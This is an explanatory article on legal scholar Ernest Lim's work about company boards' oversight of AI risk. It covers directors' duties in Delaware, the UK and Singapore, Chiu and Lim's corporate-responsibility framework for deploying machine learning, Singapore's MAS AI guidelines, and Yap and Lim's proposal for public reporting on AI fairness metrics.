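# Ernest Lim on company boards' oversight of artificial intelligence risks

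## Who is Ernest Lim, and what has he written about boards and AI?

Ernest Lim is a legal scholar who works on company law, private law (the rules for dealings between private parties, such as contract and tort), artificial intelligence and sustainability. According to his March 2026 CV on the National University of Singapore's website, he is the university's Chan Sek Keong Professor of Private Law, its vice dean for faculty development, and co-director of its Centre for Technology, Robotics, AI & the Law. He practised at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell in New York and Hong Kong from 2008 to 2011, taught at the University of Hong Kong until 2017, and then moved to Singapore. According to his Harvard University profile, he studies how to rethink the law so that it advances social and ecological justice, with a focus on Asia.

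Part of that work concerns the risks that companies run when they use AI. A company's board of directors is responsible for its direction and supervises its managers. Directors seldom see an AI system at work, yet such systems now do some of the checking that boards depend on. Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, mentions compliance monitoring, cybersecurity surveillance, financial screening and the filtering of internal complaints. If a system fails and the company loses money, its shareholders or liquidators may ask whether the directors should pay. The answer depends on which company law applies, and Delaware's law differs on this point from that of the United Kingdom and Singapore.

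### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Many of the largest American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts' rulings on directors matter well beyond the state. Lawyers often call the duty of oversight the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a healthcare company, faced criminal indictments over its payments to doctors and other providers. Shareholders brought a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, claiming that the directors should have been watching more closely. The two sides settled, so Chancellor William Allen had only to decide whether the settlement was fair. He approved it and called the claims against the directors "extremely weak", but the case is famous for what he wrote about directors' duties.

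Allen separated losses that follow from a board's decision from losses that follow from its failure to act. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not hold directors liable for a decision, even one that later looks stupid, if the board reached it through a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. Inaction was a harder question because the Delaware Supreme Court had held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963) that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system gives them timely and accurate information about the company's legal compliance and business performance. He left the level of detail to the board's judgment and accepted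 that no system will catch everything.

Allen also made liability hard to establish. If directors did not know of the wrongdoing, only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He thought a demanding test probably helps shareholders, because capable people are more willing to serve on boards if one missed problem will not ruin them.

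Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach. Two shareholders of AmSouth, a banking group based in Birmingham, Alabama, had sued on the company's behalf, and the court upheld the dismissal of their claim. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, set out the two routes to liability that the ruling left open:

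- the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls"; or
- they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", for instance by ignoring the warnings it gave.

Either route requires that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Lawyers call this bad faith, and carelessness is not enough to establish it. The shareholders in *Caremark* had alleged a breach of the duty of care, the duty to act with reasonable care, skill and diligence. The Supreme Court instead treated good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, as the law firm Morris James explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), its note on the ruling. So directors breach this duty if they knowingly make no attempt at oversight, but not if they make an honest but clumsy attempt.

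Matera points to the later *Marchand*, *Clovis* and *Boeing* cases, in which Delaware courts stressed that boards must organise their oversight around the risks that are "mission critical" to the business, especially in heavily regulated industries. In the *McDonald's* litigation, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of work.

Matera thinks AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but changes the evidence that directors need to show good faith. A board needs to know where the company's risk controls use AI and why it matters there, but it need not master machine learning, the kind of AI that derives its behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules. If an AI monitoring tool misses misconduct, the missing alert cannot by itself prove bad faith, because nobody can consciously ignore a warning that never came. But signs that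 the tool has stopped working, such as whistleblower complaints that contradict its output, may themselves count as warnings. This remains one scholar's reading. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk.

### The duty of care in the United Kingdom and Singapore

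Neither British nor Singaporean law requires a claimant to prove bad faith to show that a director breached the duty of care. Section 174 of the UK *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to use the care, skill and diligence that a "reasonably diligent" person would use. That person is assumed to have the knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone doing the director's job in that company, as well as the director's own.

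The official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* call these the objective test and the subjective test. Courts traditionally applied only the subjective test, so they held directors who knew little to a low standard. The objective test now sets a minimum standard, which the subjective test can raise but not lower. A retired teacher on a bank's board must meet the standard of a competent bank director. A former machine-learning engineer on the same board must also use an engineer's knowledge, and would presumably face higher demands over the bank's AI.

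Singapore's rule is shorter. Section 157(1) of its Companies Act 1967 requires directors to act honestly and "use reasonable diligence" in carrying out their duties. The courts have developed the standard further, most recently in *Goh Jin Hian v Inter-Pacific Petroleum Pte Ltd (in liquidation)* (2025), a decision of the Appellate Division of the High Court. The court said that special knowledge or experience raises the standard, but a lack of knowledge does not lower it. As an objective minimum, every director, executive or not, must take reasonable steps to be in a position to "guide and monitor" the company's management.

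Inter-Pacific Petroleum had two businesses, one supplying ships with bunker fuel and the other trading whole cargoes of fuel oil. Goh Jin Hian was a director from 2011 to August 2019. In the last weeks of that period, the company drew about US$146 million from two banks for cargo trades that turned out to be shams. It then collapsed, and sued him once it was in liquidation. The trial judge ordered him to pay the full sum, plus interest.

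The Appellate Division reversed that order in June 2025, though it did not think Goh had been diligent. It agreed with the trial judge that he had not known that the company traded cargoes, a business that brought in about half of its revenue, and this ignorance breached his duty of care. His email to the police after meeting the banks showed that he had only just learned of the trades.

He escaped liability because the company could not prove that his breach caused its loss. The company pointed to an audit letter he had signed, the suspension of one of its licences, and some confirmations of debt to a bank as supposed red flags, but the court found that none of them should have led him to the fraud. *Sentinels, not Sleuths*, the Singapore Judiciary's summary of the case, says that directors "are not expected to proactively uncover fraud" where nothing obvious points to it. To show that his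 ignorance of the cargo business caused the loss, the company had to prove what steps a diligent director would have taken and how they would have exposed the fraud in time, which it had not done. The court thought it a leap in logic to assume that a director who knew of the cargo business would have discovered a fraud hidden so deep within it.

In Singapore, Goh's ignorance was enough to establish a breach of the duty of care, but the claim failed on causation. In Delaware, his ignorance would probably not have established even a breach of the duty of oversight unless the company could show that he knew he was neglecting his duties.

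The case did not involve AI, but lawyers have begun to apply it to AI. The law firm Kennedys, in *Directors' duties in the digital age*, argues that directors must adequately understand how their company uses AI, including its risks and limits, though they need no technical expertise. The analogy seems fair, because a lender's director who had no idea that software made half of the lending decisions would be in much the same position as Goh. Anyone suing that director would also face the liquidators' difficulty of having to show what a better-informed director would have done about the software and how that would have prevented the loss.

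### Lim's work on companies and AI

Lim has written a good deal about both directors' duties and AI, but his March 2026 CV lists no article on directors' legal duties over AI, and he appears to have published none since.

The gap is a little surprising, because he has written about directors' duties throughout his career. In 2013 he proposed a new analytical framework for directors' fiduciary duties in the *Law Quarterly Review*, and in 2018 he wrote in the *Journal of Business Law* about how far judges should intervene in directors' decision-making. He has also applied those duties to climate risk, though his CV lists no similar work on AI. In 2021 he produced white papers on directors' liability and climate risk in Hong Kong and in Singapore, and joined four other lawyers in a legal opinion on what Singapore law requires of directors regarding climate change.

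He began writing about companies and AI in the same year, with two articles co-written with Iris Chiu, a professor at University College London. "Technology vs Ideology", in the *Berkeley Business Law Journal*, examines how far AI and distributed ledgers (the shared record-keeping technology behind blockchains) will transform corporate governance and business. "Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence", in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, deals most directly with boards. In it, Chiu and Lim argue that boards should decide whether to deploy machine learning. Its subtitle, "A Corporate Responsibility Paradigm", suggests that the argument concerns what a responsible company should do, which can go well beyond what a court would order.

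Lim published two more articles in 2022. "B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions", which Lim wrote alone for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, offers a framework for dividing losses between the suppliers that build or sell AI systems and the companies that deploy them in their business. "A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting", written with JQ Yap for the *Cambridge Law Journal*, proposes what companies should disclose about whether their AI treats people fairly. Like the work with Chiu, both articles are mainly about machine learning in general, and they came before companies widely used chatbots and AI agents. "Law by Algorithm" followed in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* in 2023.

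Lim and Phillip Morgan edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reference work of nearly 700 pages that its publisher describes as the first dedicated treatment of AI and private law. They edited other scholars' chapters and wrote the introduction together. Deirdre Ahern of Trinity College Dublin wrote the chapter on directors, so its arguments are hers and not Lim's.

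Lim has since turned to states and courts. His CV lists two articles as forthcoming in 2026. One, with PY Cheng, examines the ties between the Chinese state and private companies in China's AI development. The other, with Ilya Akdemir, argues that judiciaries only appear to share principles on AI, because the same words mean different things in different legal systems. His Harvard profile also mentions a related comparative study of how judges use AI and a theoretical project on "AI diminishment harm", which the profile does not define.

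## What do Chiu and Lim ask boards to do about AI?

In *Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chiu and Lim wrote for deployers, the companies that use AI systems in their business, rather than for producers. They wanted to guide decisions about adopting machine learning at a time when few laws dealt with it. They cite a McKinsey survey as evidence that companies focused on the opportunities and did too little about the risks.

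Chiu and Lim mention credit scoring as one use of AI but do not work through an example of it. The following example applies their proposals to the board of an imaginary Singapore bank. The bank wants to replace its old lending scorecard with a machine-learning model, bought from a supplier, that predicts whether an applicant will repay.

### Four kinds of risk

Chiu and Lim first distinguish machine learning from ordinary automation. The bank's old scorecard applies rules that somebody wrote, such as adding points for a steady job and deducting them for a missed payment, so a loan officer can trace the reason for any refusal. The new model finds its own patterns in past loans. Chiu and Lim argue that the main risk of such systems is unpredictability, which remains even if they work flawlessly most of the time. In *Managing Corporations’ Risk in Adopting AI*, a summary for an Oxford law blog,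 they widened this to "unpredictable (or biased) results". The addition matters for a lender because a model can be predictably biased.

Chiu and Lim sort the consequences into legal, regulatory, reputational, and operational or financial risks. The legal risk is that the company breaks a contract or harms an outsider, and that nobody knows how a court will divide the blame.

Regulatory risk arises partly because existing rules apply whether a person or a machine does the work. Regulation is not machine-readable, so somebody has to translate it into software and may get it wrong. Staff may then trust the software and stop thinking about what the rule was for. If an applicant invokes the "right to be forgotten" under European Union data protection law, it is unclear what the bank must do about a model that has already learned from that person's data. New rules may also arrive after the bank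 has built its systems around the old ones.

A company can lose its reputation without clearly breaking the law. Chiu and Lim's best-known example is Cambridge Analytica, which harvested Facebook users' data to target political advertising and damaged public trust in Facebook. Their idea of reputational risk is broad and also includes public unease about lost jobs and manipulated consumers.

Chiu and Lim use Tyndaris Investments, a British firm that traded using machine learning, as an example of operational and financial losses. A Hong Kong billionaire, investing through a company, VWM, let Tyndaris manage almost US$2.5 billion. After the system reportedly lost US$20 million in a day, VWM told Tyndaris to stop trading. Tyndaris sued for US$3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for misrepresentation, among other things.

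Chiu and Lim want companies to manage all four kinds of risk together. That seems sensible for the bank, because if its model turned down older applicants without good reason, the same fault could lead to a lawsuit, a fine, bad press and lost business.

### Why risk management and compliance are not enough

A bank that already has risk and compliance departments may still need to do more. Chiu and Lim criticise the "quantitative insularity" of traditional risk management, which focuses on what a company can measure and considers it from the company's own point of view. They also note that banks' risk data describe past events and often miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

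When the credit model wrongly approves a loan, the bank's loss appears in its accounts. A wrong refusal costs the bank a little interest, but the applicant may lose a house or a business, and the bank's accounts don't record that loss.

Legal compliance was also a poor guide, because in 2021 the law on machine learning was unfinished and varied between countries, so it gave companies few rules to follow. Chiu and Lim feared that companies would exploit the gaps for their own gain and leave others to bear the harm. Codes of ethics had begun to fill these gaps, but there were many, and a company had to choose one and defend its choice.

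They therefore propose "thick and broad" corporate responsibility, a framework that "sits above" any one country's law. "Thick" comes from Beate Sjåfjell and Christopher Bruner, who edited a 2019 handbook on company law and sustainability. Sjåfjell and Bruner argue that companies depend on a "social foundation" and on natural systems with limits, so sustainability cannot be a side activity. Chiu and Lim apply this idea to machine learning because the technology can also affect a community's social, economic and moral life. Responsibility must then extend to a company's strategy, governance and main operations. A bank would not meet this standard if it published AI principles but let its lending team choose the model on profit alone.

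The framework comes from work on sustainability, where writers can refer to nine planetary boundaries, such as the limits on climate change. Machine learning has no such list, so a board that accepts the framework must look beyond the company's own interests without knowing how far.

Chiu and Lim also draw on Julia Black's theory of decentred regulation, in which public regulators share control with companies, experts and others. Black thinks this suits fields with four features, all of which Chiu and Lim see in machine learning. In credit scoring they might look like this:

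- **Complexity:** nobody can fully explain why the model ranks one applicant above another.
- **Fragmentation:** the supplier understands the model, the bank knows its borrowers, and the regulator sees the whole market.
- **Interdependence:** none of them can set workable standards without the others.
- **Ungovernability:** people and organisations act on their own and unpredictably, whatever the rules say.

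Under these conditions, the roles of public regulator and private company overlap. The bank becomes one of the bodies that govern credit scoring, and Chiu and Lim conclude that it should accept public responsibilities. This conclusion is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a company that helps make the rules may just as easily bend them in its own favour. Their argument from power is more persuasive. Companies have the money and the technical lead to change how people work and borrow, so they should have to consider the social effects of doing so.

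### What the bank's board would set up

Chiu and Lim want boards and senior managers to take the strategic decisions about machine learning. They think these decisions involve company culture as well as money, since the way a company handles the risks of machine learning reflects its values. They mention other scholars' proposals for a board committee on innovative technology and a chief innovation officer. Many companies already have a chief technology officer, who mainly develops technology. The chief innovation officer would also work with the compliance and ethics staff to make sure that the company used it responsibly.

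Chiu and Lim give no test for telling which decisions are strategic. A large bank may run hundreds of models, and its directors cannot debate each one. The credit model clearly belongs on their agenda, because it will decide who gets a loan. The directors could leave managers to handle a model that sorts incoming emails.

Below the board, Chiu and Lim propose an enterprise-wide structure, a "flat" network of people from across the company, instead of leaving each department to decide alone. The bank might form a group from lending, data science, compliance, customer service and internal audit to review the model before and after launch. The data scientists may have noticed that approvals have fallen among self-employed applicants, and they are more likely to find the fault if they talk to the complaints team, which has noticed that those applicants are angry.

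Chiu and Lim call for continuing oversight from the top but do not list the reports that a board should receive. The bank's directors would probably need:

- before launch, a paper on what the model is for, how it performed in trials, which groups it refuses most often and who can overrule it;
- every quarter, figures on approvals, defaults, overrides and complaints, with a note of any changes the supplier has made;
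- immediate notice of a serious failure, such as a data error that has led to hundreds of wrong refusals; and
- once a year, an independent review, together with what customers and staff have said and how the bank responded.

Chiu and Lim also want companies to disclose how they manage these risks, even where no law requires it.

Chiu and Lim want companies to approach the people their AI affects before complaints arrive, starting with employees, suppliers, customers and perhaps regulators. Board Agenda, a corporate governance magazine, called this the "most attention-grabbing recommendation". Companies should treat these groups as potential "gatekeepers" who can help prevent social harm, as employees of some technology firms have done by influencing their employers' policies. The groups' views should be able to change decisions such as how quickly a company introduces a system and how closely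 people supervise it.

Chiu and Lim do not give stakeholders a veto, which a gatekeeper would normally have, or say what a board must do if stakeholders object. The bank can easily consult its existing borrowers, but the model may do most harm to the applicants it rejects. The board might have to ask a debt charity or a small-business association to speak for them.

Chiu and Lim also recommend a precautionary approach, in which a company considers safeguards before it decides and weighs the effects on others alongside its own costs and benefits. This does not mean avoiding new technology. The company can then experiment, perhaps in a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out an innovation within limits and under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes began in financial technology. Chiu and Lim would give outside stakeholders a part in running them and make the results more public.

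The bank could run its model alongside its loan officers for six months, on small personal loans only, and let the officers' decisions stand. The trial would show where the model's decisions differ from the officers', but not how the model would perform in a recession. Chiu and Lim raise a similar worry about supply chains, where a shock such as Covid-19 can disrupt a system's predictions of demand.

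Chiu and Lim propose prudential provision because even a careful bank will make mistakes. A company would plan to compensate people harmed by its AI even where the law does not clearly require it. They ask companies to consider how sophisticated those people are, whether they face extra risks they cannot easily manage, and whether the company gains far more than society does. A family looking for its first mortgage can do little about a faulty model, unlike a large business that can usually go to another bank. Companies in the same industry could make the provision jointly. Chiu and Lim do not specify amounts, so the bank's board would have to set a budget and decide who qualifies.

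### Could boards come to rely on AI themselves?

All of this assumes that directors will do their own thinking. The legal scholars Eleanore Hickman and Martin Petrin questioned this in a 2020 paper on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. According to Chiu and Lim, Hickman and Petrin objected that companies had begun to use machine learning to analyse information for directors, and that some might even give it a vote. In 2014 a venture capital firm appointed an algorithm to its board.

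Chiu and Lim reply, drawing on the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, that technology does not replace directors by itself. People would have to decide to replace them, and that decision would depend on its social and institutional setting. Chiu and Lim also cite other scholars' work and their own other article from that year, *Technology vs Ideology*, for the view that institutional and moral reasons will keep machines from replacing people at the top of companies on a large scale.

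This answer works well for robot directors, but less well for the likelier case in which people keep every board seat and AI prepares what they read. The compliance monitoring and complaint filtering that Matera describes are examples. Suppose the bank uses one AI tool to monitor the credit model and another to condense a thousand complaints into half a page for the board. The directors would still vote, but they would know only what the tools had selected.

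Chiu and Lim noticed this danger at lower levels of the company. They accept that enterprise-wide systems may depend on machine learning, and they want the highest level of the company to approve such uses and keep reviewing them. The bank's directors could apply the same rule to their own board papers. They might read a few complaints in full and ask internal audit to recheck a sample of refusals by hand each quarter.

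### May directors pay compensation that the law does not require?

Prudential provision raises another difficulty, which Chiu and Lim do not discuss. The money belongs to the company, and directors must use it for the company's purposes. Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, and directors in Singapore must likewise act in the company's interests. A shareholder could reasonably ask why the bank should pay people it owes nothing.

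In the classic English case, *Hutton v West Cork Railway Co* (1883), a railway company that had sold its business wanted to pay its directors and staff money they had no legal claim to. The Court of Appeal held that it could not. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that there were to be "no cakes and ale" except those required for the company's benefit. But he accepted that a company still in business may be generous if this helps the business, because one that never gave its staff more than they were owed would soon lose them.

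On that reasoning, the bank's board could probably compensate wrongly refused applicants if it honestly believed this would protect the bank's reputation or keep its customers. Section 172 also requires directors to have regard to customers, the community and the company's reputation. The board would find the payments much harder to justify if fairness were its only reason for making them.

The law seems to allow the payments mainly for business reasons, which is awkward for Chiu and Lim. They reject responsibility that rests on "the business case alone", and the considerations they list mostly concern fairness to the people harmed. A prudent board would record both a business reason and a moral one in its minutes.

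### What Singapore now asks of boards

Chiu and Lim wrote that companies using machine learning did not yet work within a "compliance landscape". This is changing in Singapore, especially for banks.

The Singapore Institute of Directors launched its *AI Guide for Boards in Singapore* on 31 July 2026. According to Chakraborty (2026), in *'No board can afford to be under-invested' in AI*, the guide is meant to make AI oversight a core part of a board's work, which is close to what Chiu and Lim wanted. The institute's *Much Ado About AI* (2025), an article in its bulletin, had already advised boards to adopt an AI governance framework, appoint a manager to lead on AI oversight and consider a technology committee.

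In their 2021 article, Chiu and Lim worried that companies saw AI's opportunities and neglected its risks. At the launch, however, the institute also worried about companies that could not turn successful trials into wider use, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, warned boards against under-investing. Teo also observed that many employees already use AI tools on their own, sometimes before their organisations do. This complicates any rule that boards should decide whether to deploy AI, since a loan officer may be pasting applicants' details into a chatbot before the directors have discussed AI.

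The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, matters more for the bank. It proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that they take effect on 7 October 2027 and cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountability, and to set the institution's risk appetite, policies and procedures.

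The other key expectations listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) are that institutions manage AI risks throughout a system's life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions remain accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide, so the bank could not blame its supplier for a faulty credit model.

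The emphasis on proportion helps boards decide which models deserve their attention, a question Chiu and Lim left open. A handbook from an industry consortium that works with the MAS also helps. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes the handbook's advice to assess how much each use of AI matters, choose controls to match, and review systems before and after deployment. The bank's credit model would presumably be among the uses that matter most.

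None of the four key expectations concerns stakeholders as gatekeepers or compensation beyond what the law requires. The MAS has taken up much of Chiu and Lim's governance structure but less of its social purpose. A bank could probably meet all four expectations while treating AI mainly as a risk to itself, the approach Chiu and Lim set out to replace.

Institutions may phase in the changes. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, gives October 2027 as the date for oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for life-cycle controls and capability. The MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. In a survey of boards in the region, reported in TechEdt's *Asia's boards place AI and digital transformation at the top*, only 31% of organisations required their directors to train in AI, and 28% had appointed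 a board member with AI expertise.

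## What should a company disclose about its AI?

Even when a board understands its company's AI well, outsiders know only what the company publishes. In their 2021 article, Chiu and Lim urged companies to disclose the risks of their machine learning voluntarily, in their responsibility reports, until the law requires it. Other scholars had suggested adding these risks to the filings required by American securities law. Chiu and Lim noted that such filings might keep companies focused on financial effects, and thought British and European rules on non-financial reporting could cover the risks to stakeholders and communities.

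Many companies base their sustainability reports on the Global Reporting Initiative's standards. Chiu and Lim thought a company could already use these standards to report some effects of machine learning, such as those on workers' safety, customers' privacy or a neighbourhood where it tests self-driving cars. They wanted the standards to deal more clearly with how senior managers decide to use the technology, how fast the company adopts it, whose jobs it threatens and whether it manipulates customers. Their list doesn't include whether a system treats different groups of people alike, which Lim took up with JQ Yap the following year.

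Yap and Lim (2022), in *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting*, propose that companies report publicly on the fairness of the machine learning they produce or use. Microsoft's 2021 annual report warned investors that its algorithms "may be flawed" and that its datasets might be biased, but it spent fewer than ten sentences on AI risks in more than 100 pages. Yap and Lim argue that investors cannot judge a company's exposure to discrimination claims from such general statements, and that investors who care about sustainability also want to know whether a company's AI is fair. European data protection law requires companies to assess the impact of high-risk data processing, but they need not publish the assessment, and the official guidance mentions no numerical tests of fairness.

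### Where unfairness enters a model

Yap and Lim concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples already labelled with the right answer, such as past loans marked as repaid or defaulted. If a bank used to refuse minority applicants without assessing them, its records will contain few of them, and a credit model trained on those records will learn little about how they repay. The labels may also reflect prejudice. A model trained on essays graded by people will pick up any bias the graders have against the way some students write.

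Developers who lack data often start from a model someone else has trained, and may inherit its faults. In ImageNet, a popular image collection for training such models, 53% of the pictures came from the United States and Great Britain. Models trained on it may be worse at recognising objects more common elsewhere. A system can also work less well for some people than others. Yap and Lim cite a study of commercial tools that guess a person's gender from a photograph, in which error rates for men and women differed by up to 20.6 percentage points. The tools did worst on darker-skinned women.

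Deleting race, sex and similar details from the data is not a reliable way to make a model fair, because the model can often infer them from what remains. In Yap and Lim's example, a weekly visit to a Mexican market is a clue that a person is Hispanic. To find out whether a model is unfair, a company usually has to compare its results for different groups.

### Why the choice of metric is a decision for the board

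A fairness metric is a numerical test for making that comparison. Yap and Lim discuss four main ones, which can give different results for the same model.

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to the imaginary bank for loans, and that 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve exactly those 90 people, and the approval rates would be 60% and 30%. If the directors wanted equal rates, the bank could approve 45 people in each group. It would then refuse at least 15 good borrowers in the first group and lend to at least 15 likely defaulters in the second.

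| Fairness metric | What should be equal in both groups | Approving 60 and 30 | Approving 45 and 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who get a loan | 60% and 30% | 45% and 45% |
| Equality of opportunity | Share of good borrowers who get a loan | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% |
| Equality of odds | The share above, and also the share of defaulters who get a loan | 100% and 100%; 0% and 0% | 75% and 100%; 0% and 21% |
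| Equalised calibration | Repayment rate among people with the same score (here, everyone approved) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 67% |

The last column assumes that the bank picks the best applicants available. The perfect predictor passes every test except demographic parity, which is the only test that equal approval rates pass. Yap and Lim make the same criticism of demographic parity, saying that it can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Demographic parity still has some merit. The second group may repay less often because banks have long denied it cheap credit, and even a perfect predictor would then continue that disadvantage.

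Real models make mistakes, and then the other metrics conflict too. Suppose the model approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group (48 people and 24), and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay. It must then approve 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second, including 12 of the first group's 40 defaulters (30%) but only 6 of the second group's 70 (about 9%). The bank cannot approve the same percentage of defaulters in each group without making one of the other two rates unequal.

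Yap and Lim cite the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who showed that if two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model cannot achieve equalised calibration and also make both kinds of error equally often in each group. Their example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It was about equally accurate for African American and white offenders, but among those who did not reoffend, it wrongly labelled African Americans as likely reoffenders twice as often as white offenders.

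Yap and Lim do not recommend a single metric, because the right one depends on which mistakes do more harm. In early screening for diabetes, a missed case can lead to lifelong illness, while a false alarm may only require another test. A company could therefore reasonably insist on equal rates of missed cases and tolerate unequal rates of false alarms.

They leave this choice to "the company" without saying who inside it should decide. Chiu and Lim's view that strategic decisions belong with the board suggests that the board should decide, at least for a system as important as the credit model. A data scientist can calculate that equal approval rates would mean refusing loans to 15 good borrowers, but is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether equal rates justify that. The directors answer for the bank's losses and its treatment of customers, so they should make that judgment or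 at least approve it.

A fairness report would give them information they need and can't get from an overall accuracy rate: how many good borrowers the model refuses in each group, how many bad loans a fairer rule would add, and which alternatives the managers had rejected.

### What companies would disclose

Yap and Lim's framework starts with a list of every use of machine learning. Only supervised models that make decisions or predictions directly affecting individuals would need a detailed report, but the others can cause unfairness too. Boston, for example, collected pothole data through a smartphone app. The app found more potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods because more people there had smartphones, so the city could easily have sent its repair crews to the wrong streets.

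For each model that needs a detailed report, the company would name its fairness metrics and explain why it chose them and how it dealt with the trade-offs. It would also publish accuracy rates for each demographic group. Yap and Lim suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal that a company has deliberately left something out. They also encourage companies to let the public test their systems, for example by uploading a few passages to a translation tool.

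The company would then disclose what it had done to reduce bias. It might have changed the training data, the model or the model's final answers, and each method has side effects. A bank might, for instance, switch a random selection of refusals to approvals, which would improve the group figures but treat similar applicants differently. Other methods only hide bias. Researchers found that techniques for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside a language system, left most of the bias recoverable. Yap and Lim therefore want companies to report their methods alongside their metrics, so that readers can tell whether a company has reduced bias or only improved its metrics.

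Finally, the company would release its training data for public inspection or, failing that, pay for an independent audit of the data and publish the result. It would also name any outside datasets and pre-trained models it had used.

Yap and Lim present the whole framework as comply or explain, so a company could depart from it if it publicly gave its reasons. Shareholders, other stakeholders and the market would judge whether those reasons were good enough. But Yap and Lim would also require an audit wherever a company withholds its data, and they speak of sanctions for companies that fail to explain deliberate omissions, which is hard to reconcile with a footnote in which they deny proposing any prescriptive rules or sanctions. Comply or explain also works better for people with some power over the company, such as shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote against the directors,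 than for people without it, such as rejected loan applicants.

### The Apple Card and a wrongful arrest

Yap and Lim test the framework on two controversies. In the first, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Goldman Sachs had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit on the Apple Card, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no breach of fair lending law. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses' limits could differ if, for example, only one was named on the mortgage.

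Yap and Lim argue that Goldman Sachs could have reduced the misunderstanding by listing the attributes its model considered. They also argue that it should have reported both a group metric and a measure of whether similar individuals got similar results. That seems right but incomplete, since a table of averages would hardly have told Hansson's wife why her own limit was so low. American law forbids lenders to consider an applicant's gender, so if Goldman Sachs had used gender to correct its model, an honest fairness report might have revealed a breach.

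The second case began when Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams, an African American man, after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. DataWorks Plus supplied the software, which included components from two other companies. Its general manager said the company's checks on such components were not "scientific" and that it had not formally measured accuracy or bias. Yet a year earlier, a US government study of 189 algorithms, including some from both component makers, had found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones.

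Yap and Lim would have required DataWorks Plus to publish its false matches and missed matches by age, gender and race, with advice on how to interpret them. The police needed that advice because they had to decide whether to act on a match but knew less about the software than its supplier did. The imaginary bank would likewise know less about its credit model than the supplier that sold it, so its directors could not publish a useful fairness report unless the contract entitled the bank to the supplier's test results.

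### Objections to fairness reporting

Companies may object to the cost, and may ask why they should explain a model's decisions in more detail than a loan officer's. Yap and Lim reply that the expense is part of the cost of using AI, and that a company can inspect a model's training data but not all the experiences that shaped a loan officer's judgment. The second reply is stronger. They don't estimate the cost, which could be heavy for a small lender.

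Yap and Lim take trade secrets more seriously. A company could describe only the general type of model it uses, and it can usually explain how it reduced bias while revealing little about the model. Training data are harder to share, because they may be valuable to competitors and contain customers' private details. They suggest a licence that allows people to inspect the data only for fairness, but admit that a rival could secretly train a model on the data. For privacy, they propose that regulators protect companies that follow official guidelines on anonymising data from liability. Anonymising a dataset can change what it shows about fairness, so companies would have to declare what they had altered.

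Yap and Lim concede that an annual report describes a company's AI at only one point in time. If a recession changed who applied to the bank, its model could become unfair months before the next report, so the directors would still need regular internal figures.

A company might also produce all the right documents without thinking about them. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) fear that the paperwork required by the European Union's AI Act could turn directors' oversight into a performance. Chiu and Lim worried similarly about "washing", or consulting stakeholders only for show. Yap and Lim's best protection against this is requiring companies to give reasons, since it is harder to write a convincing account of why the bank rejected equality of opportunity than to tick a box marked "fair". But companies soon learn to copy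 one another's explanations, and somebody has to read them critically.

### How far has the law moved?

Yap and Lim hoped that fairness reporting would follow climate reporting, which the United Kingdom made compulsory for certain large companies in 2022. So far, lawmakers have mostly adopted parts of the idea. Hedge Fund Law Report's *New AI Rules*, a review of 2022 developments, describes New York City as the first place in the United States to make companies audit the AI they use for hiring and promotion.

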